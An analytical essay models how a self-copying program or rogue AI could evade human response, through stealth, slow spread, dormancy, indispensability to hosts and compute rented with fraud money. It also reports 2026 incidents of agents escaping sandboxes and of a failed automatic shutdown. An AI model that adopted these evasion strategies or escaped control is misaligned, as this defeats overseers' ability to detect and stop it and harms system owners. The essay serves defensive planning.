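In the plateau model of Weitz and colleagues, with an R0 of 3 and a gradual response, an epidemic in a population of 10 million levels off at 100 deaths a day. Deaths in the model can stand for whatever harm makes people careful, such as lost files or stolen money. Suppose people see only a share v of the harm. They then react as if the daily toll were v × δ, and growth stops when

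δ = δc × (R0 − 1)^(1/k) / v

If people see a tenth of the harm, the plateau rises from 100 deaths a day to 1,000. They still cut their contact to a third of normal, but only once ten times as many people are infected each day.

A plateau that high would not last long. If 1 percent of infections are fatal, it means 100,000 infections a day, enough to infect two thirds of the population in 67 days instead of 667. Most of the people a later vaccine could have saved would already have caught the disease. If people saw only a hundredth of the harm, the formula would give 10,000 deaths a day. Deaths in this model would not reach that level, because immunity would keep the peak under 4,000 a day even if nobody reacted.

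A self-copying program has more to gain from hiding than a disease does. When avoidance fades with the danger, at most a third of this population can escape infection, so hiding can add no more than that third to those infected. Patching has no such limit, but many owners will not patch until they hear of an attack, as the Slapper worm showed.

A program can also weaken the signal by doing less harm. If each infection did a tenth of the damage, there would again be 100,000 infections a day at the plateau, but the total harm would be the same as with the original, visible program. An infection that goes unnoticed because it does little harm is a much smaller problem, unless the program does nothing at first and a great deal of harm later.

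Some real malware has stayed hidden for years. Eshghi and colleagues cite Regin, which ran from 2008 or earlier until researchers discovered it in 2014, and even then they could not tell what it was doing. But its makers wanted to reach particular targets, not cause a mass epidemic. The makers of Stuxnet, which attacked the control software of centrifuges, also had particular targets. They worried that it was not spreading enough and released a faster, riskier version, and defenders found it after it had spread beyond its target area. These cases suggest that malware is harder to hide when it spreads widely. But both programs were eventually found, so they can't show how often malware stays hidden for good.

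### What it costs to spread slowly

A program that makes fewer attempts to copy itself attracts less attention, but it also spreads more slowly. Whether this tradeoff helps the program depends on how people discover it. They may notice it only when many machines are infected. But specialists also examine software without waiting for victims to complain, as security companies do with new npm packages, so they can find the program while few machines are infected.

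Suppose that every infected machine has a chance q of giving the program away each day. If the number of infected machines doubles every T days, the average number infected at discovery is about

0.69 / (q × T)

With q at one in 10,000, a program that doubles daily has infected about 6,900 machines by the time someone finds it, while one that doubles every ten days has infected about 690. The slower program's copies have been on their machines longer, so each infected machine has given people more chances to find it.

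If the defenders then take five days to respond, the fast program doubles five more times and reaches about 220,000 machines, while the slow one grows by 41 percent to just under 1,000. To reach as many machines as the fast program, the slow one would have to be more than 200 times as hard to find on any given machine on any given day.

That might be possible, because a very fast worm is extremely conspicuous, as Slammer was when its traffic overloaded networks within minutes. Discovery is also much less likely on some machines than on others, since hardly anyone examines a printer or a security camera. But the calculation does show that spreading slowly has a drawback, even for a program with no deadline. Over the months a slow outbreak takes, owners also replace machines and install updates for unrelated reasons.

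### Outrunning the response

A fast program can succeed without hiding at all, if it finishes before people act. An outbreak that meets no response for n doubling times grows by a factor of 2^n:

| Response lag, in doubling times | Growth before the response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times |
| 5 | 32 times |
| 10 | about 1,000 times |
| 20 | about a million times |

Going from one case to 10 million takes just over 23 doublings, so little time is left to prevent more infections by the twentieth. Slammer infected its 75,000 targets in only about 16 doublings.

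Whether a delay is dangerous therefore depends on the doubling time. The Australian government learned of the intrusion into its Medicare portal 84 days after it happened. In that time, a self-copying program that doubled every week would have grown about 4,000-fold, while one that doubled every three months would not quite have doubled once.

The lag includes the time people need to work out what they are facing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was behind the attack proved key to shaping an international response. An exercise like this can show what officials would want to know, but not how long it would take them to find out. In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI took days to realise that they were investigating the same incident, even though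 they were willing to cooperate and were in contact with each other.

Defenders can anticipate too, and they gain as much from it as the attacker does. Cutting the lag from 20 doubling times to ten reduces the growth from a million-fold to a thousand-fold. The easiest way to shorten the lag is to decide on the response in advance and automate it. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Companies are also experimenting with layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and shut down the resources they need to keep running. The companies need several layers because a powerful AI system runs across many computers, so switching off one would not stop it.

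Such brakes have to work when they are needed. The automatic shutdown that should have stopped OpenAI's escaped agent in September 2026 failed. They must also raise few enough false alarms for staff to tolerate, and false alarms do more harm the faster and more automatic the defence is. If one run in 10,000 is dangerous, an alarm that always catches it but also goes off in 1 percent of harmless runs will produce about 100 false alarms for each real one. If every alarm stops the work, somebody will soon propose making the alarm less sensitive, and if it does not, the staff may learn to ignore it.

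### Making avoidance expensive

In Geoffard and Philipson's model, the prevalence at which a person starts protecting themselves rises in proportion to the cost of protection. In the earlier example, this threshold was 1 percent. If protection cost a hundred times as much, the threshold would be 100 percent, and the person would never protect themselves, however well informed and alert they were.

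A self-copying program that anticipates the response could therefore benefit from being useful, or from depending on something its hosts need. A company that suspects the program running its payroll and customer service has to weigh that suspicion against the disruption of losing both for a week. OpenAI faced a similar choice after July 2026, and kept the connections that its research environment could hardly function without.

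Shutting down the internet would be the most disruptive form of avoidance. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines it as a last resort against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens people on a large scale. Part of this scenario comes from the "rogue replication" threat model that Clymer, Wijk and Barnes set out for METR in 2024, in which an AI copies itself across the world's computers and coordinates the copies.

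Vermeer concludes that shutting down the internet would be very difficult and probably would not fully work. The internet has many redundant connections, controlled by many organisations in many countries, and a capable AI might find routes that remained open. People would also lose much of what they rely on for finance, public safety and industrial control. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every machine, and coordinate that work without the internet. The universities that disconnected during the Morris worm had the same problem on a small scale.

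He is no more hopeful about the other two options he considers. Setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics might not disable the AI and could start a nuclear war. Software designed to hunt the AI down, or to compete with it for computing power, is speculative and could itself get out of control. He concludes that governments need to plan before a crisis and, above all, to prevent one.

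Disconnecting could still be useful against a self-copying program despite these findings. Vermeer looked only at measures with global reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice. He left out local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting the power to a data centre, though he thinks they are likely to be critical. An owner who disconnects a hospital protects it even if the rest of the world stays connected.

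A partial shutdown could also slow an AI more than it would slow an ordinary worm such as Slammer, because the files that make up a large AI model are far larger. Vermeer thinks that disabling the busiest physical connections would remove the fastest routes first and seriously hinder the AI's spread, though it would never cut off everything. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy at a gigabit per second, and more than nine days at a hundredth of that speed. Slower copying lengthens the doubling time, which gives a slow response a better chance of arriving in time.

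### Waiting for people to relax

A program could also wait for avoidance to fade. The SARS virus could not do this because it died out with its last patients, but a copy of a program can sit on a disk or in a backup for years and restart the outbreak once owners have reconnected their machines.

The main reason to doubt that waiting would work is that patches can remain in place after the alarm fades. While the program waits, more owners patch, leaving it fewer targets.

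How much this helps depends on the people who never patch. Rescorla projected that 32 percent of servers would remain vulnerable after Slapper. For a worm with an R0 of 16, the value in the model of Code Red, Rt among them would be

16 × 0.32 = 5.1

A worm that waited would still spread, although two thirds of the servers would be safe from it. It would die out only if owners brought the share of vulnerable servers below one sixteenth, or about 6 percent. In Rescorla's study, fear alone did not bring the share anywhere near that low, but automatic updates might.

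This arithmetic no longer applies if the program can exploit a second, unknown flaw, because nearly everyone is susceptible again. But defenders can find and fix any flaw it uses widely, so it can keep doing this indefinitely only if it discovers new flaws faster than people fix them. An AI that is good at finding flaws might manage that for a while. Defenders can use similar AI systems to look for the same flaws first, and it is hard to predict which side would benefit more.

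### When both sides plan ahead

*A Dynamic Game Solution to Malware Attack*, by Khouzani, Sarkar and Altman, models this contest as a game in which each side chooses its best strategy, knowing that the other will do the same. A worm spreads through a network of mobile devices, and the defender decides how fast to send out patches and how many incoming messages the devices should accept. But patches use up capacity, and devices that refuse messages also refuse legitimate ones.

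The worm can destroy an infected device immediately or later. Destroying it does damage at once but stops it from infecting others. If the worm waits, it may lose the device to a patch.

Khouzani and colleagues look for a defence that minimises the worst-case damage when the worm's strategy is chosen with full knowledge of that defence. Suppose one defence loses 10 devices if the worm strikes early and 40 if it waits, while another loses 25 and 30. Waiting does more damage in both cases, so the second defence is safer because it loses at most 30 devices rather than 40.

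The best defence is to patch as fast as possible and accept as few messages as the service can bear, then stop patching and return to normal. This limits the number of devices the worm can ever exploit, which caps the damage whatever the worm does. In simulations, the worst-case damage was substantially lower than with defences that stayed constant.

The worm in this model knows exactly what is coming and still can't exceed the limit, so foresight doesn't always win. The defence also doesn't depend on prevalence, since patches go out at full speed from the start, however few devices are infected. But the model assumes that the defender notices the outbreak immediately, has a working patch and controls every device, and that the worm can't infect the machines that distribute the patches. Foresight is most useful for preventing these conditions.

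Eshghi and colleagues' model removes most of these advantages. Its network has no patches and can't identify infected machines. It detects only the traffic that spreading causes, and in one version it cuts contact as that traffic becomes more visible, which is prevalence-elastic avoidance against an attacker who expects it. They find that the attacker does best by prioritising spread at first and stealth later, and that the defender's errors in judging the situation change the damage only slightly.

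In their simulations, though, the best possible plan did only about 10 percent better than the best rule of thumb they tried. This suggests that perfect planning may add little to a reasonable strategy. The 10 percent gap does not measure the value of stealth, because a rule of thumb can also include stealth.

Both models assume that machines meet at random, and neither was fitted to an actual outbreak. Together they suggest that the defender's starting position matters more than which side predicts the other better. A defender who notices the infection early and has a patch can limit the damage even if the attacker knows the whole plan. A defender who lacks a patch or doesn't know where the infection is can mostly only slow it down.

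### Selection without foresight

Natural selection can produce some of the same effects without any planning. Suppose everybody stays at home as soon as they feel ill. One strain of a virus has an R0 of 3 and does 30 percent of its spreading before symptoms appear. Another has an R0 of 2 but does 60 percent before symptoms. The first then has an Rt of 0.9 and dies out, while the second has an Rt of 1.2 and grows, because more of its spreading happens before people know to stay at home.

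However, selection does not always favour mild or inconspicuous strains. In *The influence of social behaviour on competition between virulent pathogen strains*, Pharaon and Bauch (2018) modelled a population that adapts its behaviour while a more virulent mutant competes with an established strain. The population's reactions could allow the mutant to invade even if its R0 was lower than the established strain's. In some situations, making people think the established strain was more severe helped the mutant.

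A simple case shows how behaviour can reverse the order of two strains. Give the established strain an R0 of 3 and the mutant an R0 of 2, and suppose people's precautions reduce transmission of the first by 60 percent and of the second by 30 percent. Their reproduction numbers become 1.2 and 1.4, so the mutant now spreads faster. (These figures are an illustration and do not come from Pharaon and Bauch.)

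Something similar could happen to AI agents in training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If an agent gains from unauthorised actions, and monitoring catches and penalises only some of them, training will tend to preserve the rest. OpenAI's agents, for example, may have learned in training to build message boards without any agent foreseeing the response.

Selection can adapt a program only to responses that have already happened, and the failures that drive it also help people, who learn what to look for from each conspicuous variant they catch. A program that plans can prepare for a response nobody has yet made, but it has to predict that response correctly, and people are hard to predict. During SARS, patients in Taiwan avoided clinics as though the danger were about nine times what Bennett and colleagues calculated. A program that expected a response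 in proportion to the risk would have greatly underestimated how much they stayed away.

### Can AI systems copy themselves?

To act as an anticipating replicator, a current AI would first have to be able to replicate. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that success rates in its self-replication tests had risen from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. In December 2025 it still judged a model unlikely to succeed in the real world.

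The two findings are compatible. If making one working copy takes five steps, and each step succeeds 60 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 8 percent of the time (0.6^5). Real companies also have defenders, who may be absent from a test.

Even a program with a low success rate can spread if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before someone stops it. If each attempt had an 8 percent chance of success, a copy that made 20 attempts would produce 1.6 copies on average, enough for the numbers to grow. If people stopped it after ten attempts, it would produce 0.8, and the program would die out. Failed attempts leave traces, so a program that fails often is also easier to catch.

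The institute's judgement predates the incidents of 2026, in which agents escaped their sandboxes and got onto other organisations' servers. Those incidents make some of the steps look easier than they did, but they do not show that an AI can complete the rest, including finding and keeping machines powerful enough to run it.

An AI might also rent computers rather than break into them, and voluntary avoidance would then be a poor defence. A worm harms the owner of the machine it infects, but a company that rents out computers may lose nothing by serving an AI that pays with money from fraud. A company that loses nothing has no selfish reason to refuse such customers, however common they become. The fraud's victims have plenty of reason to be careful, but disconnecting their own machines would not take any computers away from the AI.

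Law or liability would then have to make computing companies check their customers. That could be easier than persuading millions of owners to patch, as long as only a few companies have machines that can run the most capable models. It would become harder if models able to copy themselves ran on ordinary hardware, because far more owners would have to be persuaded.
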